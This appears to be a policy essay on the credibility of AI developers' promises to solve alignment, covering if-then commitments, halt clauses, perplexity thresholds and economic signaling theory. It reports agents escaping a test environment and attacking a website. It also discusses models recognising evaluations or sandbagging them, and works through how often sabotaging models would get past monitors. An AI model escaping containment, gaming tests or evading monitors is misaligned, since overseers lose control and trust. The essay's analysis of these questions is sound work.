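# Conditional commitments and the credibility of promises to solve AI alignment

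## The promise that alignment will be solved, and why it is doubted

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. The job falls mainly to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their systems still sometimes do things nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that hundreds of its agents, programs that can take actions on their own, had broken out of a test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated a website, according to *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, an AFP report on TechCentral.ie.

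Incidents like this one have intensified an old dispute. One side wants developers to pause, or the law to restrain them, until somebody knows how to make much stronger systems safe. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. The other side often answers that companies will solve the technical problem while building the technology, so a pause would give up large benefits for little gain.

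Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a San Francisco conference that he was "very confident" in his company's and the industry's ability to develop AI safely, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss ‘confident’ industry can police AI safety* (2026). He has also agreed that the industry needs to pace itself, so his confidence is not an argument for developing AI as fast as possible. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in the same week that the United States needed no new laws and that safety "is an engineering problem". He added that a company whose product is not going to be safe should pause and get it right, but he left that judgement to the companies, which in his view already answer to market forces.

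Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in a post that developers have "a strong natural incentive" to align their models because people will not want agents that are misaligned with them. His example was Meta's own decision to delay its Muse agent over safety and security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He responded to the proposal to slow capabilities until alignment catches up by saying that trust and alignment are themselves becoming "the most important capabilities" (Mint, *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*). His argument has some merit, since an agent that ignores instructions is a bad product. But customers can only punish the faults they notice, and the definition of alignment includes how a system behaves when nobody is observing it.

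The argument predates current models. In 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, the forum essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argued against a pause partly on the ground that alignment research was going well. Its main evidence was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This method had turned hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants. The essay could therefore point to results, but they came from assistants that mostly answered questions and are weak evidence about agents that act for hours on their own.

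Alek Westover, now a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has suggested that people who build AI find the expectation that alignment will be solved so appealing because they want aligned systems and do not want to stop building, and alignment research seems to let them have both.

### A claim that nobody can show to be false

Little could ever count as evidence against the claim that "alignment will be solved in time." If a developer makes the claim in 2026 and the problem is still open in 2029, the developer can reply that time has not run out, since nobody set a deadline. If a model does serious harm in between, the developer can call it an operational lapse. If critics ask to see the solution, the developer can point to whatever methods it is using. The claim also comes with no test, and the developer faces no penalty if it turns out wrong. But it has an immediate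 political effect, because a legislature persuaded by it in 2026 does not pass AI regulation that year.

Even people working in good faith might not be able to tell whether they had solved alignment. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, another older forum essay, predicted a "fairly ambiguous situation" as the default outcome. Developers would then have to gamble on deploying a superhuman system or hold it back without knowing whether they needed to. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work.)

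Sceptics of AI risk make the same charge against people who predict catastrophe. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the best-known book predicting human extinction from AI, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, does not supply the evidence that the book's title leads a reader to expect. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run an AI company, which is a reason to treat their argument with care but does not refute it. If they are right, neither the forecast that alignment will be solved nor the forecast of catastrophe can settle the policy question by itself. But a developer controls its own conduct, so it can say today what it will do if its forecast fails, an option that people who predict catastrophe do not have.

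Developers also have a good reply to the complaint about dates: nobody can schedule a research result. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment said that even getting language models to refuse harmful requests reliably, without refusing nearly everything, was an open problem with "no guarantee" of a solution within any particular timeframe. If researchers cannot honestly date a solution to that problem, they can hardly date one for alignment as a whole, which is much broader. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He was estimating the benefit of more time, and he neither gave a date for solving alignment nor promised to solve it.

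A vague promise to solve alignment may be sincere, and vagueness may even be the honest way to talk about an unsolved problem. But a developer that only wanted to deflect criticism would use the same words. A sincere developer could distinguish itself with a different kind of promise, one that leaves the date of the solution open but commits the developer to what it will do if the solution is late.

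### Amodei's sentence

Dario Amodei came close to a promise of that kind on 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and "I believe it is possible to build AI safely". Then, in brackets, he adds: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". (The rest of the essay asks for binding legislation and a slower pace, so he is hardly a spokesman for running flat out.)

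This is already better than a bare assurance because it states a condition under which his own company would stop, and it makes no exception if rivals carry on.

The promise to solve alignment can be compared with a standard if-then commitment, in which a developer promises that if a model reaches capability X, work will stop until safeguards Y are in place. In the Carnegie Endowment's example, X is the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is that consumers can't easily get such help from the model. X is a property of the model, so testers can look for it, though imperfectly. According to the primer, probably nobody will ever be able to rule the ability out completely.

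Amodei's "if" depends on what Anthropic's leadership believes, which outsiders cannot inspect. An observer in 2028 who sees Anthropic still training new models could not tell whether the evidence still favours Amodei's belief, or whether it turned a year earlier and the company has not accepted it. The only outward sign that the condition had come true would be the stop itself. Nobody could catch Anthropic breaking this promise, so keeping it would earn the company very little trust.

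Critics objected to the sentence within days. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes on Substack, found no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or of why he expects that he would find out if this were untrue and then stop. Mowshowitz also wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. That question affects how to read the brackets. If Amodei stopped believing that AI could be built safely, he would still worry about authoritarian states, and he does not explain why that worry would no longer be a reason to continue.

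Lifland (2026), also of the AI Futures Project, quotes the same words in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but disagrees about the facts. He thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, and he calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous". He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China from there. Most of the policy dispute is over whether many years are needed or only Amodei's extra year or two, and the two have no agreed measure of progress for judging who is closer to the truth.

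### Three tests for a promise

A developer would have to add at least three things to its bare promise before outsiders could hold it to its word, and each fixes a different fault in that promise.

A **halt clause** is the part of a commitment that requires development or deployment to stop while safeguards are missing. It gives a promise to solve alignment a consequence for failure, which the promise otherwise lacks. It also ties the deadline to a level of capability instead of a calendar year, so the developer need not predict when alignment research will succeed. If the research is late, the developer has to wait, whereas under a bare promise the public would bear the risk. Companies have accepted this principle before. The Carnegie Endowment quotes a pledge by sixteen of them not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.

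The **verifiable resources** test concerns effort. A halt clause takes effect only at the end, and until then outsiders can't tell whether a developer is seriously trying. Assurances of effort tend to be vague. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the November one, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them, but he gives no figure. Zuckerberg, in the post that Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, claims that a significant majority of Meta's computing power goes toward serving people rather than a race for self-improving AI, but he also gives no number that anyone could check. To pass, a developer has to state an amount, define what counts towards it, and let someone outside the company inspect the records. Stating an amount is not enough, as OpenAI's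 2023 pledge of computing power for alignment would show.

**Published success criteria** supply the missing test. Before the result is in, the developer writes down what evidence would show that a system is aligned well enough for a given use, and what evidence would show that it is not. This may be the hardest of the three to meet. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case, "even in theory", that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If that is right, a developer's honest criteria would for now mostly list what it cannot yet show. Such a list would still be useful, because a company that cannot say what success would look like has little basis for telling legislators that success is coming.

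A halt clause without success criteria is weak, because the company that has stopped also decides when it may start again. Tech Trenches' newsletter piece *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about the training delay Anthropic announced in the November essay, which lasts until Anthropic is satisfied by a standard that Anthropic itself sets. If a promise has success criteria but no halt clause, everybody could see that the developer had failed, but the developer could carry on regardless.

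### Meaning a promise and keeping it

Much of the public argument about these promises is about motive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that interpretations of Amodei's September essay ranged from a marketing ploy before a stock-market listing to a sincere warning that did not go nearly far enough. He takes Amodei at his word, sensibly reasoning that one can find flaws in the plan without doubting Amodei's sincerity.

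A developer may sincerely promise to stop and still be unable to keep the promise. A rival may be about to overtake it, shareholders may object, or the executive who made the promise may have left. The people who must judge whether the condition for stopping has been met may also be the ones who least want it to be met. Westover's remark about wanting alignment without stopping raises this last concern.

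Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to relying on him. In a companion note to newsletter readers, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he writes that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", and points out that the concern had not been enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. "Cannot" goes too far. Amodei claims that a reputation for responsible practice helps Anthropic recruit, and that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But Karpf's objection only requires that conscience and commercial interest sometimes diverge, because that is when a promise to stop matters.

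Supporters of conditional commitments say much the same. The Carnegie Endowment primer, whose author helped develop the idea, warns readers not to expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei also thinks self-regulation is not enough, because a single noncompliant company could endanger the public. People can support conditional policies without opposing a pause. *We're not ready*, a forum essay by a supporter of such policies, says a legislated American moratorium on larger training runs would probably be a good thing.

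If a regulator can enforce a halt clause, a cynical developer would stop about as surely as a sincere one. The three tests therefore mostly measure reliability, and they reveal motive only indirectly, through what a company is willing to sign and give up. Westover adds that it is hard to believe a company that says it will stop later, once things are dangerous, whereas one that sacrifices something to slow down now shows that it is serious. Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock, of the policy organisation LawAI, proposed an experiment along these lines after the November essay. He suggested that somebody write the strong federal bill that Amodei describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports or opposes it.

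## How an if-then commitment is written

Developers began publishing if-then commitments in late 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had developed the idea with Holden Karnofsky, who later wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer. In what METR called a responsible scaling policy, a developer states what level of capability its current protections can handle, and at what point continuing would be too dangerous until the protections improve. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose organisation METR grew out of, defended such policies that autumn without claiming that they were enough. He thought a global, enforced pause would reduce the risk further, but he supported the policies because he expected them to make regulation easier and give outsiders something definite to criticise.

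The name "if-then commitment" comes from a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. They wanted companies to say, while governments were still writing rules, which safety measures they would take if their systems proved to have specific dangerous capabilities. They also wanted independent experts to scrutinise the details. A company that offers such a policy as a substitute for regulation therefore goes against the proposal's purpose.

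### The parts, in one example

Karnofsky explains the parts through his example of the novice and the weapon of mass destruction, here a chemical or biological one.

The **trigger**, which he calls a tripwire, is the capability that makes the commitment apply. His example is a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. A model reaches the trigger if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Without figures like these, a developer could argue indefinitely about whether a somewhat helpful model was helpful enough to reach the trigger.

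Researchers can't run the experiment that would settle the question, because it would mean letting amateurs release a weapon, but they can approximate it. They can give volunteers laboratory tasks that are as hard as the real ones but involve a harmless pathogen. They can have a human expert advise novices over Slack, in the role of a future model, to learn where advice helps most. Or they can ask the model biology questions, which was the usual method when Karnofsky wrote. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to replace an expert, but one that answers them all may still be useless to someone working in a laboratory.

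Easy tests stop reassuring anyone once models pass them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes pairing each trigger with a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run and use to make a decision. For the weapons trigger, the model would have to guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task that is as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but no remaining practical test could show this, so the developer should assume a strong possibility that the danger is real. Developers can use tests that are easier to run as screens, provided that any model able to pass the limit eval would also pass them.

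Test results also depend on how hard the testers tried. Better prompts, extra training or more tools may bring out an ability that the first attempt missed. Because of this, and because most tests are easier than the real task, a commitment needs a safety margin, so that the developer's duties begin when tests suggest the capability is near, before there is proof that it has arrived.

The example then requires two safeguards. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent determined users from getting the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. Both safeguards can be tested to some extent. A red team attacks the system and certifies the protections against users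 only if its attacks fail, and the research organisation RAND has published guidelines on how much security is needed to stop different kinds of thieves.

Under the halt clause, a developer that cannot provide these safeguards may not deploy the model or even store it. If the developer discovers the model's abilities only after training is finished, it is already storing a model it promised not to store, so in practice it has to pause at the warning signs.

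Someone must also decide whether the model has reached the trigger, and someone else should check that decision. In 2024, two companies' policies involved the board of directors or the wider company in key decisions, and both mentioned outside audits. Karnofsky expects the approach to depend in the long run on qualified external auditors and regulation. He also expects the commitments to change, since he regards present work as "experimenting and prototyping". A commitment therefore needs a rule for amending it, because the promise means very little if the developer can rewrite the trigger the night before a test.

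Many drafts also include a **competitor clause**, which makes a developer's duty depend on what rival developers do. In Karnofsky's sample wording, a company may stop honouring its commitment if somebody who does not honour it is close to building more capable models. He includes the clause because a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. That concern is serious, but the clause also releases the company when it is most tempted to continue. Unless the text names another judge, the company itself decides how close the rival is.

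### Why wait until the risk appears

A developer could instead put every safeguard in place now, or stop now. Karnofsky favours waiting mainly because strong safeguards are expensive and may delay useful products, and a conditional promise imposes that expense only on models that need it. In principle, he writes, the safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, counting the benefits lost through delay or restriction. Because that is a high bar, he looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of doing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. AI-assisted fraud is his example of a threat that may fall short, because banks would probably respond to the early cases by improving their defences before losses grew too large. Where a safeguard is quick and cheap, he sees no need for a condition, since the developer can adopt it as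 soon as the risk looks at all plausible.

His other reason is political. People who expect dangerous models next year can sign the same text as people who never expect them, because the first group expects it to bring protections soon and the second expects it to require little more than some testing. The text also helps with planning, since a company that forecasts a dangerous capability in two years knows how long its security team has to prepare.

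All this assumes that the warning comes before the harm and that the safeguards can follow in reasonable time. Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments are poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, and that they are unlikely to be cautious enough for people who believe the risks are huge and imminent. But he has a good answer to companies that want more research before they commit to anything. These companies build larger systems without waiting for a thorough analysis of costs and benefits, so they should not wait for one before they commit to safeguards.

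### Why misuse is easier to write down than misalignment

Karnofsky sketches six possible triggers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and one concerns cheap mass persuasion. These five are mainly dangers from people who use a model to do harm. The sixth is the closest to misalignment. It applies when AI can do all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company for a similar total cost, or when it dramatically speeds up AI progress compared with 2022 to 2024. Even this trigger describes only what a model can do, not whether it would do what its developers intend.

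Misuse depends on a capability, and testers can look for a capability by helping the model to show it. They have human experts to compare it with, and they know roughly what steps a weapon requires. Misalignment depends on what a model tends to do, and a model that behaves well in a test may be aligned or may have recognised the test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating or training them, and expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A model could also do badly in a capability test on purpose. So a clean result gives some reassurance about weapons, but much less about misalignment.

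A trigger based on observed misbehaviour, such as a model deceiving its testers, covers only models whose misbehaviour somebody notices. The usual solution is to base the trigger on capability. Once a model could do serious damage if it were misaligned, the developer must show either that it is not misaligned or that it would be caught and stopped if it tried to do that damage.

This makes the "then" harder to specify than the "if". Karnofsky calls the required safeguard "assurance against rogue AI", meaning a strong plan to avoid, detect or counter a model that seeks power against its developers' wishes. Ideally, he writes, a fairly wide consensus of alignment researchers would support the plan. He adds that it is unclear how or when anyone will be able to provide this assurance reliably. Unlike in the weapons example, where the developer knows what it has to build, the developer here would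 promise to wait for something that nobody can yet specify.

### A commitment about misalignment, written out

A developer that wanted to make such a promise all the same could write something like the following. The figures are only illustrative.

> This commitment covers any model that can do the work of our main research teams at a similar total cost. Every month during training, and again before any employee uses the model for research, an outside team will test it on twenty unpublished research projects that each took our staff one to four weeks. The team may retrain the model and give it tools to get its best performance. To leave a safety margin, our duties begin when the model completes five of the twenty projects without human help. Before we release the model or use it for research, we will show that (1) our monitors catch at least 95 percent of sabotage attempts by copies of the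 model that the outside team has trained to commit sabotage, (2) neither the model nor any single employee can copy its weights or switch off a monitor, and (3) four out of five independent alignment researchers accept our safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe in this use. While any of these safeguards is missing, we will run the model only for safety research in an isolated environment, and we will not train a more capable one, whatever our competitors do. The outside team decides whether the model has reached the margin. Our chief executive may order a halt, but only the board may lift one, and only when the safeguards are in place. The outside team may read our training records and test logs, and it will publish its findings within thirty days without asking our permission. We may make this text stricter at any time. A looser version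 takes effect one year after we publish it with our reasons, and it never applies to a model that has already reached the margin.

The trigger is reasonably clear, but it measures danger only indirectly. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 would probably not have met it, because breaking into a website doesn't require the full ability of a research team. A careful developer would add a second trigger for such incidents.

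The test resembles a limit eval, and permission to retrain the model makes it harder, though not impossible, for the model to hide its ability. The monthly schedule can also fail if capability jumps between tests. Pachocki reports such a jump in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year, and after it upgraded to a stronger model, they began answering long-standing questions one after another. A margin of five projects in twenty helps only if models improve slowly enough for someone to test them while they are within it.

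The safeguards are the weakest part of the draft. Copies trained to commit sabotage may behave differently from a model that became misaligned by itself, so success against the copies might not carry over. The 95 percent figure is also less reassuring than it looks. The draft omits what happens after a catch, which matters more than the percentage. If a model made twenty independent attempts, whether or not it was caught, the chance that at least one got past the monitors would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the developer shut the model down at the first catch, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of getting through its first attempt and a 1 in 400 chance of getting through its first two.

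If Westover is right that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a dangerously capable model, the five researchers, if honest, would keep refusing approval. The commitment would then be a pause of unknown length that begins at a known level of capability. Some people would see this as an advantage, but a company's directors should at least understand it before they sign, because a company that expected to meet the condition easily is the most likely to break its word when it cannot.

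The halt clause is plain and has no exception for competitors. It allows research in isolation, which researchers need to finish the safeguards, but the July incident showed that isolation can fail. The rules on decisions and checking take the judgement away from the people who most want to continue, but they still depend on the company letting the outside team in, paying it and not replacing it with a friendlier one. Because the document is voluntary, the amendment rule can't stop the company from withdrawing it entirely, though the year's delay ensures that everybody could see the company break its word.

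### Thresholds that companies share

A halt clause without a competitor clause puts a company that signs alone at a disadvantage. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers adopt common thresholds instead. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they put forward two principles. The first, which is not a typical if-then commitment, calls for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, since something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. On this view, solving alignment would not be enough to justify building without limit, a notable position for the heads of a frontier developer. The limits could loosen as people gain confidence in safety techniques and as human abilities grow.

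The second principle is closer to Karnofsky's form. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman want the criteria to focus on **monitorability**, which is how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Their reason is that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

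They would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, together with other evaluations. Pachocki (2026) had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average of −log *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower scores are better.

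OpenAI reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appear once log-perplexity fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68, but he does not know which ones and acknowledges that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

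That admission is the best argument for Pachocki's yardstick, because Karnofsky's triggers cover only dangers that somebody thought of in advance, while a limit on perplexity would also stop a model whose dangerous ability nobody had imagined. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, Pachocki wants developers to commit not to cross such a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

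Pachocki himself acknowledges several weaknesses in the measure. Mint's *Explained* quotes him as saying that developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare, and that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It also misses progress after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning in written steps made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. As a result, Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's scores show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-5.2 would probably not have crossed a limit set slightly past GPT-4. That is a serious failure for a trigger, so the commitment would have to rely heavily on the "other evaluations".

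Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal model's perplexity would have a floor, and nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it. Evenly spaced perplexity thresholds would therefore allow larger and larger leaps in intelligence between one threshold and the next.

Outsiders cannot check the scores either, according to the Greek outlet Infocom, relaying TechCrunch. OpenAI measured them on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits the sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this and finds the measure highly useful, at first for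 comparing models within one family. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric to track and set limits around. An auditor could solve some of the problems of comparison and verification by scoring every company's models on a secret set of test data, but the scores would still not capture reasoning.

The proposal leaves out most of the parts that would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. They also do not say how much monitorability would be enough, and they leave it to "society" to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its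 future. They call this a commitment, but outsiders could not check whether its condition had been met, just as they could not check Amodei's belief.

This is an opening bid in a negotiation over shared rules, so it has to leave some terms open. OpenAI also gave up some secrecy by publishing its scores. But it could have named the score at which it would stop if other developers agreed to do the same. This would have committed it to nothing unless they agreed, and it would have given them a specific offer to accept or refuse.

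Governments could also make if-then commitments. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, and others have proposed a conditional AI safety treaty whose signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders if AI came too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes would help judge when that point had come. The treaty would address competition between rivals better than any company policy can, since a state that has stopped training has a strong incentive to check that the others have stopped too. But it would still be hard to tell when to halt, because that depends on whether AI is misaligned. Like companies, the institutes would have to rely on tests that models may evade, and governments would argue over what the results meant.

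### Late tests, moving thresholds and triggers that never apply

Critics of if-then commitments object that a model can do harm inside the company before anyone has finished evaluating it, and that a team testing for weapons advice may overlook some other danger. Karnofsky replies that developers can rely on the margin and on early, easy tests that give warning before a model becomes dangerous. This works for gradual progress in a known direction but is weaker for sudden jumps. A developer can answer part of the objection by testing during training and before internal use, as in the draft above, but only if it accepts that false alarms will sometimes stop training.

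Thresholds also loosen over time, because people get used to abilities that would once have alarmed them, and a company can always decide that its old trigger was naive. Supporters of retroactive commitments therefore want developers to honour the promises people would have made in 2020, before anyone had a product to protect. Someone writing then might well have said that developers should stop if an AI system broke out of its test environment and attacked a website.

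The exercise is a useful check on complacency but a poor rule. Nobody can establish what a company would have promised, and some promises from 2020 would have been mistaken, since people then knew little about how these systems would develop. Karnofsky expects many of today's tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning, and a developer that could never revise its commitments would be stuck with its errors. A company that loosens a trigger long before any model comes near it may have learned something, but if it waits until a model is about to reach the trigger, there is reason to suspect that it did not want to stop.

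The most cynical objection is that developers choose triggers that will never be met. They write the commitments themselves and know roughly what their next model will be able to do, so they can set the trigger just above that. Karnofsky observed in 2024 that companies had published their triggers with little explanation of how they chose them, but he did not blame them, because waiting for thorough research could have taken years. His own requirement that the potential damage be very high also pushes triggers upwards. A high trigger can still be honest, since a commitment that stopped harmless models would waste money and lose support.

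Outsiders have some ways to tell the difference. Karnofsky suggests that AI safety institutes and civil society groups publish their own triggers for comparison. A developer could also publish, with each trigger, an estimate of when a model will reach it and the test result that would show this. If its models then pass every test it named and the developer still finds that the trigger does not apply, it will have to explain why in public.

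## What makes a promise believable

Even if a developer publishes a commitment with a clear trigger, a halt clause and outside judges, a legislator might reasonably doubt that the developer's directors mean the promise or will keep it. Economists and political scientists studied both doubts long before AI companies existed, mostly in cases involving house buyers, job applicants and nuclear powers.

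### Talk that costs nothing

**Cheap talk** is a statement that requires no sacrifice to make, binds nobody and cannot be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard analysis. In its model, a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. If their interests differ somewhat, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. The closer their interests, the more the receiver can learn.

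An example with invented numbers shows how a vague statement can be believable when an exact one isn't. A regulator wants the strictness of its rules to match the risk, with both measured from 0 to 1 and every level of risk equally likely beforehand. The developer knows the risk and wants rules 0.1 less strict than that. If the regulator believed any number it was given, the developer would understate the risk, so the regulator can't believe exact numbers. But the developer can still inform the regulator by saying only "low" if the risk is below 0.7 and "high" if it is above. The regulator then sets strictness at the average of the range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". At a risk of exactly 0.7, the developer wants a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both. It prefers 0.35 at lower risks and 0.85 at higher ones, so it gains nothing by using the wrong word. The regulator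 learns which range the risk is in, although "low" covers 70 percent of all cases. If the developer wanted rules at least 0.25 less strict than the regulator does, it would say "low" whatever the risk, and the regulator would learn nothing.

Altman's statement that he is "very confident" is cheap talk in this sense. It may still carry some information, since he would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else. But strict rules would cost his company money they wouldn't cost the public. Outsiders can't measure how much his interests differ from theirs as a result, so they don't know how much to discount what he says.

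A promise is more believable if somebody can check the facts behind it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older kind of model, in which the speaker may withhold information but cannot lie. Silence is then revealing, because the developer with the best safety record publishes it, the next best publishes to avoid being taken for something worse, and so on until only the worst developers have a reason to stay quiet. This works only if the audience knows that the records exist and an inspector can confirm them, which is a good argument for the verifiable resources test.

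### Signals that sort developers

When nobody can check the facts directly, an expensive act may reveal them. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how, with an example in which employers cannot tell good applicants from poor ones. A poor worker is worth 1 to the employer and a good one is worth 2. Getting *y* units of education costs a poor worker *y* but a good worker only *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A poor worker who got the education would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he takes the wage of 1 instead. A good worker who gets it ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she studies. The employer is therefore right to believe that educated workers are better, even if education teaches them nothing.

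The signal works because it is easier for the good worker to send. If it were equally hard for both, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. A **costly signal** is an act that burdens a sincere party less than an insincere one. A billion dollars spent on research that makes a chatbot more obedient may be a sensible investment for a company that cares only about sales, so it reveals little about what else the company cares about. Agreeing to let outsiders veto a release reveals more, because a developer that means to respect their judgement gives up much less than one that means to release anyway.

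Spence also shows that a signal can be more demanding than it needs to be. Any education requirement between 1 and 2 would separate the two groups in his example, and raising it within that range only makes the good workers worse off. He adds that a characteristic may be informative for some jobs and not for others. Similarly, a developer's heavy spending on guarding its model weights shows that it takes theft seriously, but is weak evidence that it would halt over misalignment.

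Bayes' rule turns this into numbers, again invented. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer is sincere. It then signs a pledge. If every developer would sign, sincere or not, the chance that this one is sincere is

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 50 percent,

so the observer has learned nothing. If all sincere developers would sign but only one in five insincere ones, it is

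0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83 percent.

A refusal would be even more informative in this second case, since only an insincere developer would refuse. In practice, a sincere company might refuse because it thinks the pledge is badly written, so real refusals prove less. How much a company's choice reveals depends on who else would have signed, so a pledge signed by sixteen companies at once reveals little about any one of them, however strict its wording.

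The figure of one in five also may not last. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists several problems with such signals, including that a company can easily send one without doing what it stands for, and that a signal's meaning shifts as people respond to the rewards for sending it. Once a published safety framework helps a company win contracts and fend off regulation, cynical companies publish one too. If four in five of them did, the 83 percent would drop to 56 percent.

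### When the promise falls due

Even a sincere developer may have a reason to break its promise later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) described the general problem, now called **time inconsistency**, in which a plan that is best when someone makes it may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. The paper's simplest example is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. If the government announced that it would never pay for flood protection there, people would not believe it, because they know that once the houses exist, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them. So they build the houses, and the government then has the army's engineers build dams and levees.

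A developer that promises to halt faces the same difficulty. The promise brings most of its benefits early, such as easier recruitment and less pressure for regulation, but the sacrifice comes later, when the company has already paid for the training run. Investors resemble the people who build on the flood plain. If they expect the company to carry on, they pay for data centres that would stand idle in a halt, which makes halting more expensive. None of this requires bad character. Kydland and Prescott write that policymakers should be denied discretion because choosing the best action at each moment produces the bad result, even though policymakers are not "stupid or evil".

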